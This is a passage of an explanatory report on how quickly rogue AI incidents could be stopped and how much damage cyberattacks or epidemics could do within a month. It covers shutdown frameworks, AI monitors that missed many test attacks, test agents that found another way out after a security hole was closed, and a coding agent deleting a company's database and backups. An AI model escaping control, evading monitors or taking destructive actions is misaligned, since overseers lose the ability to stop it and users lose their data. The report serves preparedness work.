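An emergency plan mainly shortens the time it takes to decide on a shutdown. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers write down how staff should escalate an incident and practise this regularly. Staff who have rehearsed know whom to call and who can order a shutdown. Drills can also make the shutdown itself faster by revealing beforehand that a switch doesn't work or that the only person who can use it is on holiday.

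Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's exercise on a robot insurgency thought the United States would struggle to shut down dangerous machines and had no detailed plan for doing so. The participants also noted that many robots may be imported, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers. Arranging that help during an attack could easily take up much of the month.

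Some preparations help at an earlier stage. Somani and colleagues recommend protecting employees who report problems, which could speed up detection. They also recommend sharing information about large computing resources, which could make it easier to trace a system and find the machines to switch off.

China has begun to include AI in its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national plan from February 2025 that lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines for generative AI services define ten types of incident and four levels of severity. Much of the technical detail is still missing. Zhang and colleagues want developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures for each level of dangerous capability. They compare this to fire-resistant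 construction rather than fire escapes, so the main benefit would be preventing emergencies rather than responding to them faster.

Severity levels save time only if each one has an assigned response. Gruetzemacher matches three classes of incident to measures that depend on whether an AI system is deliberately resisting control.

| Class | Deliberate resistance | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
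| 0: at most one data centre affected by the measures | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic shutdown, required human approval |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
| 2: widespread infrastructure shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across countries |

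He suggests moving up a class when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. Agreeing on such a threshold beforehand would leave officials with one less thing to argue about while the system was running.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and which people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. A circuit breaker almost eliminates decision time, but a false alarm in class 2 could deprive people of electricity, food and medical care, so he reserves automatic action at that level for extreme circumstances. If a system resists, people would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the danger was over.

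Choosing between the two columns requires knowing what kind of incident is under way, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how to tell. OpenAI's response to the outage of 4 July shows why this matters. Staff closed the security hole behind it and let the tests resume without recognising how the agents were working together. Although the agents were trying to pass a test, they adapted as an adversary would and soon found another way out.

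OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is close to a circuit breaker, since staff must pause the work unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The alert should reach them within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In July, the shutdown began 22 days after the first alert that staff traced to the test. The new monitoring needs about 20 per cent more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI eventually wants to make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic.

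Changes to hardware could also make a stop faster to carry out. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence could stop copies on many machines without anyone visiting them. According to Axios, the organisation says that existing versions of the technology still need protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass it, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all advanced AI chips. Withholding licences would not stop copies running on older chips that lack the mechanism.

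### Making the same delay less harmful

Preparation can also reduce the damage done while people are still responding. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that society should adapt to dangerous AI capabilities as they spread, because developers cannot keep all of them under control forever. It distinguishes measures that make a harmful use less likely, measures that keep it from causing harm, and measures that limit the consequences. A hospital that keeps its backups for a year is taking the third kind of measure.

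Adaptation can also speed up the decision. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order drastic measures if they know society can cope with them. In the earlier example, a $1 billion shutdown was worth its cost only if a $2 billion harm was more than 50 per cent likely. If backup systems reduce the cost of the shutdown to $200 million, the harm need only be more than 10 per cent likely, so officials can act earlier, on weaker evidence.

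Such investments take much longer than a month, and most have to be in place before the first harmful act. Gruetzemacher considers food supplies and electricity especially important. He also wants people to keep physical control over the emergency shutdown of power systems, so that no AI system could block a shutdown through software alone.

### Defending with AI

Defenders can use AI to speed up detection and investigation. In July 2026, Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and the connections between those alerts exposed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse the attacker's recorded actions. Within hours, the agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys, work the company would normally expect to take days.

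Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models for the investigation, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that they could run on their own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

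Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an emergency. The safeguards still have a purpose, because an attacker could submit much the same material while pretending to investigate it. AI companies could approve trusted defenders in advance, so that no one has to check their identity during an attack.

AI monitors can also miss many attacks. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's system missed 20 of the attacks in all ten monitoring trials and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often the system would catch ordinary misbehaviour. But they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a single AI monitor to catch a system that is trying to evade it.

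### The danger of a permanent off switch

Powers to shut down AI systems could do harm. An official might use them against a company that had criticised the government, or an attacker might take control of a shutdown switch. In two of RAND's four exercises, participants raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building switches into many kinds of machines. Some also doubted that a switch would work once an attacker had compromised the machine, and Smith and colleagues report a suggestion that the switch should be physically built in.

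Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, replies that the government already uses such powers without proper rules. He argues that in the Fable and Mythos suspension of June 2026, Washington had to improvise with a trade measure that was not designed for AI emergencies, had no defined thresholds, and offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Writing the rules beforehand, he says, would let officials choose a milder measure, such as slowing a system down.

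This is a good answer to the objection that new powers would make arbitrary shutdowns possible, because such shutdowns are already possible. It is less convincing as a response to concerns about deliberate abuse, since an official who wants to punish a company can also misrepresent whether it has crossed a threshold. A short time limit and a prompt court review would make abuse harder without delaying the first stop.

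Protecting a shutdown switch against failure involves a harder trade-off. Gruetzemacher recommends that a system disconnect automatically if its circuit breaker is compromised. This would prevent a rogue AI from staying online simply by disabling the switch, but it would also let an attacker cause a shutdown by tampering with it. An unwanted shutdown would do little harm to an experimental model, but a hospital or power company that relied on the system would need a way to keep working without it before adopting this safeguard.

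## Damage to computer systems and money within a month

The fastest digital damage on record took seconds or minutes, so even a same-day court order could not have prevented it. Whether such damage lasts depends mostly on repair.

| Case | Time to do the damage | Size | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, January 2003 | 10 minutes | At least 75,000 computers | Hours to days |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | A few minutes | Almost $1 trillion in share value | About 20 minutes |
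| NotPetya, June 2017 | Hours | Over $10 billion | 10 days for Maersk to rebuild its computers |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers | 10 days for about 99 per cent |
| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | 9 seconds | One company's database and backups | Over 30 hours |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | 20 minutes | $6.3 billion | Days for customers; under 1 per cent of the money returned after five weeks |

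### Damage in minutes, repairs in days

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. At that initial rate, one infected computer would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because many networks had no capacity left for the worm's traffic. IT World Canada lists cancelled flights and failed cash machines among the effects.

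Slammer did not damage the computers it infected. Restarting a machine removed the worm, and a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier kept it from coming back. SpaceDaily quotes Nicholas Weaver, one of Moore's co-authors, as saying that a slightly larger version could have erased the machines' hard drives. Defenders had no time to protect the data. Recovery was easy because whoever wrote the worm had left the data alone.

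NotPetya destroyed data. It spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It also hit the Danish company Maersk, which ran almost a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity. Maersk's staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and handled most of the cargo by hand in the meantime. The attack cost the company up to $300 million.

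A power cut in Ghana made this recovery much easier. Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled who could log in to its network and that backed each other up. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which the power cut had disconnected before the attack.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Even this fast response did not fix the 8.5 million computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. The airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

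Lost money can be recovered faster than damaged computers can be restored if someone has the authority to reverse the transactions. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall of 5 to 6 per cent in US share prices within minutes. A circuit breaker on a Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, prices recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The cryptocurrency market has no comparable authority. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that a crash on 10 October 2025 wiped out $19 billion of positions that traders had taken with borrowed money. The exchange Binance paid about $600 million in compensation, though its founder, Changpeng Zhao, denies that it was a main cause of the crash.

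The fastest case in the table involved the AI coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using it. On 25 April 2026 the founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that the agent had deleted the company's main database and its backups the previous afternoon, in a post quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. One command was enough because the cloud provider, Railway, deleted the backups along with the data. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, some of PocketOS's customers could hardly do business for over 30 hours.

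Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the data was recovered. Damage that looks permanent on the first day may therefore be temporary, but PocketOS could not have known that its data would come back when the backups disappeared. Only a restriction on what the agent could delete, or a backup it could not reach, would have helped.

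### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous record for a cryptocurrency theft was $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group, but North Korea denies involvement. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the exchange's incident report, which traces the attack back to June.

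| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer installs tampered software; Binance notices, replaces the computer and changes the credentials |
| September | Attackers posing as recruiters infect another employee's computer |
| 20 October | Through that computer and an internal AI tool, they take control of two more engineers' devices |
| 29 October | They move $6.3 billion out of Binance in about 20 minutes |
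| Within an hour | Other companies freeze $2.4 billion of it |
| 3 November | Binance reports that it has replaced 98 per cent of the affected assets |
| 12 November | US authorities announce court permission to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion |
| Early December | The first $27.8 million returns to Binance |

The attackers had a head start of at least 121 days from the June breach, at least 29 days from the infection in September, and nine days from 20 October. The visible part of the attack lasted 20 minutes. An AI system that prepared in the same way could use up almost its whole month before any money moved.

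Binance handled the first breach well, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who he worked with. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that Binance detected 57 other threats it linked to North Korea, while its security software missed the infection in September. Employees may also be slow to report this kind of trick. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, points out that reporting it can mean admitting to looking for another job on a work computer.

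How much AI contributed to the theft is disputed. The day after it, two specialists told The National that they had seen no sign that AI was involved (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). Binance then disclosed that the attackers had hijacked its internal AI tool. Segal thinks the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no language model (UA.News, *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*). Zhao, who no longer runs Binance, warns that AI can search code for flaws far more thoroughly than people can (Asianet Newsable, *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*).

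Segal's account fits the published steps better, since most of them relied on deceiving employees and on overly broad permissions. However, Binance could not easily tell whether the attackers also used AI on their own computers, for example to write convincing messages. Either way, the hijacked tool shows the risk of giving an AI tool wide access to engineers' computers. Anyone who takes over the tool gets the same access, and the tool itself could misuse it.

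How much of the stolen money could be frozen depended on the type of currency. Stablecoins are tokens tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar, and their issuers can freeze them anywhere in the world. According to CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, two issuers, Circle and Tether, froze $2.4 billion within an hour. About another $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether, which no company can freeze.

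Two weeks after the theft, CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* put the total frozen at more than $2.7 billion, but a judge normally has to decide who is entitled to seized funds before anyone gets them back. Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* describes the first return as $27.8 million, which is 0.4 per cent of the stolen sum. That money came back sooner than the rest because the issuer could move the frozen tokens without the thieves' consent and Binance had obtained a worldwide freeze order from a court in Abu Dhabi.

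Thieves occasionally return stolen money, but victims can hardly rely on it. In September 2026 an attacker took about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $319 million, from the Liquid Network in 36 minutes and later returned 85 per cent of it, according to TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Many attacks exploit a software flaw that the victim has not yet repaired. Attackers need time to find the flaw and start using it. Repairing it also takes time, because developers have to write a fix, called a patch, and every organisation that uses the software then has to install it.

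Attackers are getting faster by one measure. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the list was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But attacks had begun on or before the day of publication for 23 per cent of the flaws, down from 29 per cent in 2025.

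Defenders, meanwhile, are taking longer to patch flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. They had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists as used by attackers. A likely reason for the slowdown is that organisations had 50 per cent more critical flaws to patch. CPO Magazine points out that the data end in October 2025, so this year's more capable AI models cannot explain it.

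Defenders have less time to spare than the gap of more than a month between 43 and 80 days suggests, because attackers can choose which flaws to exploit first and need only one victim that is late to patch. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication. If an AI system began exploiting a flaw on the day it was published, an organisation that took the median 43 days to patch would be exposed for the whole month and almost two weeks more. CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days.

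It isn't clear that AI has sped up attacks yet. The number of flaws that attackers use within a month has hardly changed since 2024, at about 200, although the number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent in half a year. But Rapid7 (2026), which looked only at serious flaws, found that the number of newly disclosed flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Garrity also found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for flaws in general. Attacks often come to light months after a flaw is published, so the numbers for 2026 will probably rise.

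### Whether early access to strong models helped defenders

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to let defenders use its Mythos Preview model before attackers had anything comparable. About 50 organisations took part at first, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

The partners found more flaws than they were used to handling. They and Anthropic found over 10,000 serious ones in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older AI model. This is the best evidence that early access helped, because Mozilla also fixed the flaws it found.

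Results were much less impressive for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for each stage of the work.

| Stage, up to 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 5,087 |
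| Patched | 629 |

Critics see such figures as a sign of failure. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Attackers were known to have used just two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

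VulnCheck's count of 217 is much lower than Anthropic's 629 partly because the ledger covers only some of the findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compares the two counts and concludes that some of the criticism is valid and some is based on a misreading of the data. It also notes that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft patch in their own products. The choice of total matters even more. Maintainers have patched 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, but VulnCheck's count is 0.6 per cent of everything the models found. The 12 per cent figure is a fairer measure of maintainers' speed, since they can't patch a flaw that nobody has told them about.

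Maintainers also have to deal with false alarms. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 reports and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that patch their own code can move faster, and in three weeks they used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws.

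Glasswing's effect on attacks is hard to measure because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Attackers have used only a small number of flaws, which may be because defenders patched the important ones in time or because few of the flaws were useful to attackers.

On a rough calculation, a month's early access would clearly have been too short for a typical organisation to patch a serious flaw. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against hacking, 63 days after launching Glasswing. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw from Mythos Preview, and organisations need a median of 43 days to patch their systems. At a total of 57 days, a typical organisation could patch a flaw before the release if it was reported in the first week, but not if it was reported a month later. These times come from different groups, and the slower half of organisations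 would still be exposed.

### Which digital damage lasts

Stolen money can meet the first test of lasting damage, because the bitcoin and ether taken from Binance may never be recovered. But the exchange covered its customers' losses, so the harm to them lasted only days. The thief's use of the money may have longer-lasting effects. US officials accuse North Korea of funding its weapons programme with stolen cryptocurrency. A rogue AI could spend the money on computing power, and $2.4 billion would pay for 24,000 projects the size of the attack on HAWK.

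Destroyed equipment can meet the third test. The Stuxnet program wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2009. Large power transformers would be a more serious loss for most countries, since a replacement can take two years or more to arrive. In the best-known attack on a power grid, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but engineers restored it within six hours by operating switches by hand.

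Deaths meet the first test immediately, even if the computers recover quickly. After criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals in June 2024, one hospital trust found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. A long power cut could kill many more people. When the Texas grid failed during a winter storm in February 2021, millions of people lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most from cold. An attack that cut the power for several days in such weather could have similar results, although no attack caused the Texas failure.

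Lost trust is harder to classify because it can spread far beyond the original victim. In April 2026, hackers stole almost $300 million from a small cryptocurrency project and used much of it as security for loans on a larger platform, Aave. Investors then withdrew about $9 billion from Aave within days, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026). That is about 30 times the amount stolen. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that two thefts that month caused one platform to fail, and that the attackers appear to have used AI to choose their targets.

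Binance lost far less trust relative to its size. Users withdrew about $5 billion after the theft, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Майже половину активів, викрадених під час хакерської атаки на Binance, вдалося заморозити*. That was 3 per cent of the $162.8 billion the exchange had reported holding. By 3 November, hourly deposits again exceeded withdrawals. Binance's promise to cover all losses probably helped, but a smaller company could not have afforded to make it.

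### Many victims at once

Society can probably recover from cyberattacks alone. Attacks usually destroy information but leave the machines intact, and people can restore the information from a single surviving copy. In the meantime, they can often work by hand, as Maersk's staff did. The CrowdStrike failure hit thousands of organisations on the same morning, and almost all the computers were working again within ten days. NotPetya did more severe damage in Ukraine, where a senior official estimated that it wiped a tenth of all computers. It hit banks, hospitals and power companies together, yet the country continued to function. A rogue AI would also have a reason to limit the damage, because it would need electricity and working computers itself.

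But these victims recovered with help from a world that was still working. Maersk could buy new computers and fly staff to where it needed them. CrowdStrike's customers had intact data and a supplier that could explain the fix. If an attack destroyed data at thousands of organisations, they would compete for the same specialists and equipment:

time to repair everyone = victims × days per repair ÷ repairs possible at once

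Suppose each victim needs ten days of help and there are enough specialists to help 100 at a time. Helping 1,000 victims would take 100 days, and helping 10,000 would take 1,000 days, or almost three years. That would meet the third test even though no single repair takes longer than Maersk's. The real delay would probably be shorter, because some victims could repair their own systems and new specialists would learn on the job. It could also be longer if the victims depended on each other. For example, power companies need telephone networks to coordinate a restart, and telephone networks need power.

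Simultaneous attacks would be most dangerous if they also reached the backups. If a company's three backups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent, but it rises to 10 per cent if one stolen password opens them all. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database for a similar reason. An AI system that went unnoticed for a month could look for shared weaknesses like these at many companies, or corrupt the data until the last good copies expired, as in the hospital example.

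No observed attack has combined Slammer's speed with NotPetya's destructiveness and a month of preparation at thousands of organisations, so the recoveries so far are good evidence about attacks on one company or one type of software, but much weaker evidence about an attack on many systems at once. Companies can reduce the danger cheaply by keeping one backup physically disconnected, as Maersk did only by accident in Ghana, and practising how to restore from it.

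## Epidemics and released information: harm that continues after the AI is stopped

Maersk could begin rebuilding its computers within days because NotPetya had already done its damage. An epidemic, by contrast, would keep doing damage after people had stopped the AI system that helped start it. Information the system had made public could also keep doing harm, because copies would remain on other people's computers.

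AI agents have already leaked private files, putting them into public datasets in July 2026. No known epidemic has involved an AI agent. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

### How far a disease spreads in a month

The speed of an epidemic depends mainly on two quantities. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The generation time is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. If an outbreak begins with I0 people, then after n generations

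new infections in the latest generation = I0 × R^n

total infections so far = I0 × (R^(n+1) − 1) ÷ (R − 1)

Suppose ten people catch a disease with a reproduction number of 2.5. If the generation time is 5 days, 30 days contain six generations. The sixth adds 2,441 infections and brings the total to 4,062. If the generation time is 10 days, there are three generations and the total is 254.

| Days after the first infections | Total with a 5-day generation time | Total with a 10-day generation time |
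|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 35 |
| 20 | 644 | 98 |
| 30 | 4,062 | 254 |
| 60 | 993,404 | 4,062 |

New infections double about every 3.8 days in the fast outbreak and every 7.6 days in the slow one. If nobody acts, the slow outbreak is just as dangerous in the end, but it gives people an extra month to respond.

The calculation assumes that everyone can catch the disease, that nobody changes their behaviour and that every generation takes equally long. It also assumes that each infected person infects exactly the average number of others. With many diseases a few people cause most of the infections, so an outbreak that starts with ten people can die out by chance. The figure of almost a million for day 60 is not a forecast, since people would have noticed and reacted long before then.

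Officials would still notice late, because symptoms take time to appear and laboratories take time to report. If an infection takes ten days to become a confirmed case, officials on day 30 can see at most the 644 infections that existed on day 20, or 16 per cent of the day 30 total.

Suppose control measures then reduce the reproduction number to 0.8, so that each generation of infections is smaller than the one before. In the fast outbreak, measures that start on day 20 hold the final total to about 2,200 infections. If they start ten days later, the total is about 13,800, or about six times as many. Measures that start on day 30 also have to stay in place for almost six months before new infections fall below one per generation, even though the AI system has been off the whole time.

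### How long the response to COVID-19 took

The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019, about three weeks before the first official report. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) gives most of the later dates.

| Date | Event | Days since the first official report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authorities report a cluster of pneumonia cases | 0 |
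| 12 January 2020 | China shares the virus's genetic sequence | 12 |
| 22 January | A WHO mission reports evidence that people infect each other | 22 |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan | 23 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 2 February | The United States bars most foreign travellers who have recently been in China | 33 |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 71 |
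| 2 December | The United Kingdom authorises the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine | 337 |

Scientists had the virus's genetic sequence, which they need to design tests and vaccines, within two weeks of the report, but official decisions took longer. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree, so WHO declared an emergency only a week later, about 50 days after the first known illness. By then there were 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them in 18 countries outside China. *Timeline COVID-19*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, adds that WHO had to admit an error in assessing the risk, though Taiwan is not a WHO member and has its own reasons for recording such mistakes.

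So within a month the virus had left the country, and the first international decision had only just been made. Nobody had to find a culprit before responding, which saved time compared with a cyberattack. But if a deliberate release looked like a natural outbreak, nobody would be looking for an AI system to stop. A biodefence commission, as summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, thinks the United States is still not fully ready to identify who is responsible for a biological attack.

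### Vaccines within 100 days

According to CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, the first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised in record time, 326 days after the release of the virus's genetic sequence, and others took up to 706 days (*What will it take?*, 2022). Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* puts the toll during those 326 days at 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths, and says both are probably underestimates.

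The 100 Days Mission, launched in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a threat. For COVID-19 that would have meant a vaccine in April 2020, when the world had recorded fewer than 4 million cases.

The target is still out of reach for many products. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) reports that research funding kept falling through the 2024 financial year, most steeply for treatments, and that the outbreaks of 2025 again exposed weak early detection. Most candidate products have stalled in Phase 1, the first stage of testing in people, according to the secretariat's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026). The secretariat closes in 2027. Some areas have improved, including vaccine technology and African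 countries' ability to make and approve their own products. James Anderson, who chairs an alliance of drug companies, blames the delays on policy and incentives rather than the science, though his members would benefit from better incentives.

Even a successful mission would deliver its first doses more than two months after the test month had ended. Until then, people would depend on cruder measures that they can start the same day, such as distancing, masks and isolation of the sick. How well these slow the disease matters more than whether the vaccine takes 100 days or 120. In the example with a 5-day generation time, 100 days contain 20 generations. If the measures held the reproduction number at 1.2, ten initial infections would grow to a total of about 2,250. At 2.5, the formula gives 1.5 billion, but the real total would be lower because the disease would have begun to run out of people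 to infect.

### Looking for outbreaks in sewage

Earlier detection would make those measures far more effective. With many viruses, infected people shed the virus's genetic material into sewage, often before they see a doctor and sometimes without ever feeling ill. Health agencies can test sewage for a particular virus or sequence all the genetic material in a sample. Sequencing everything is more expensive, but it can in principle reveal a virus that nobody knew to look for.

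In 2022, routine tests of London's sewage found poliovirus, although nobody had been paralysed. The samples dated back to February, but health officials did not announce the finding until 22 June, partly because isolated traces appear in most years and only repeated, related findings pointed to spread within the city. Traces of an unknown virus would be harder to interpret.

The infection also has to be common enough to show up. Suppose a city of a million people has a system that raises an alarm once one person in a thousand has caught the disease. The fast outbreak passes that level between day 20 and day 25. That is late, but it could still come before a doctor reports something unusual. Each five days of earlier warning would cut the later total by a factor of about 2.5. Most cities have no system that searches for unknown viruses, so the first warning would probably still come from a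 hospital.

### Planning an experiment and carrying it out

All this concerns what happens after a release. Whether an AI system could cause one within a month is a separate question, and the evidence is sharply different for planning than for laboratory work.

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology questions and computer-based problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several leading AI models, while others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

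*Novice Uplift?*, a critical reading of the study, points out that the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so they were still wrong most of the time. This is a fair objection to calling them experts, but it is less reassuring about AI systems acting alone, because the models often did better without a novice. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

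The advantage almost disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants used harmless materials to practise tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Their only training was in safety rules and, beforehand, in how to use AI. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

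| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 per cent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent |

People with AI got further through the intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a slight disadvantage as well as a large benefit. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

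How long this result will hold depends on why AI helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory skill has to be learned by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, presumably because videos show what to do with your hands. But researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told the Hindustan Times much the same. Better models can correct the advice, but people would still need to practice the techniques.

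The trial is therefore a weak guide to the models of late 2026. Its results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after it ended, so a repeat with current models would probably also be somewhat out of date when published. The trial also tested only novices. Trained biologists can recognise bad advice and already have the manual skill, so they might gain more, but there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of them. In a project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI used GPT-5 to improve a simple laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. The model's suggestions worked, and the company stressed that progress in biology depends on running experiments and testing the results.

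Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. They had also expected 27 per cent of the people with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5 per cent did, so they had greatly underestimated how difficult laboratory work is.

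### Why the physical work would probably take more than a month

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that building a bioweapon requires a long series of steps that must all succeed, and that AI helps mainly with the research and planning at the beginning. If seven steps each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole series succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

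That figure allows one attempt per step, but a persistent group would try again, so the low probability would become a long delay. In an invented example where each attempt takes a week and half of them fail, seven steps would take 14 weeks on average. Even if the AI system's advice prevented every failure, the work would still take seven weeks, because advice can't make living things grow faster. Olvera's account of real projects also suggests long delays. Materials spoil, equipment breaks down, and people have to test the result of each stage before they can trust it. Some of this testing takes months.

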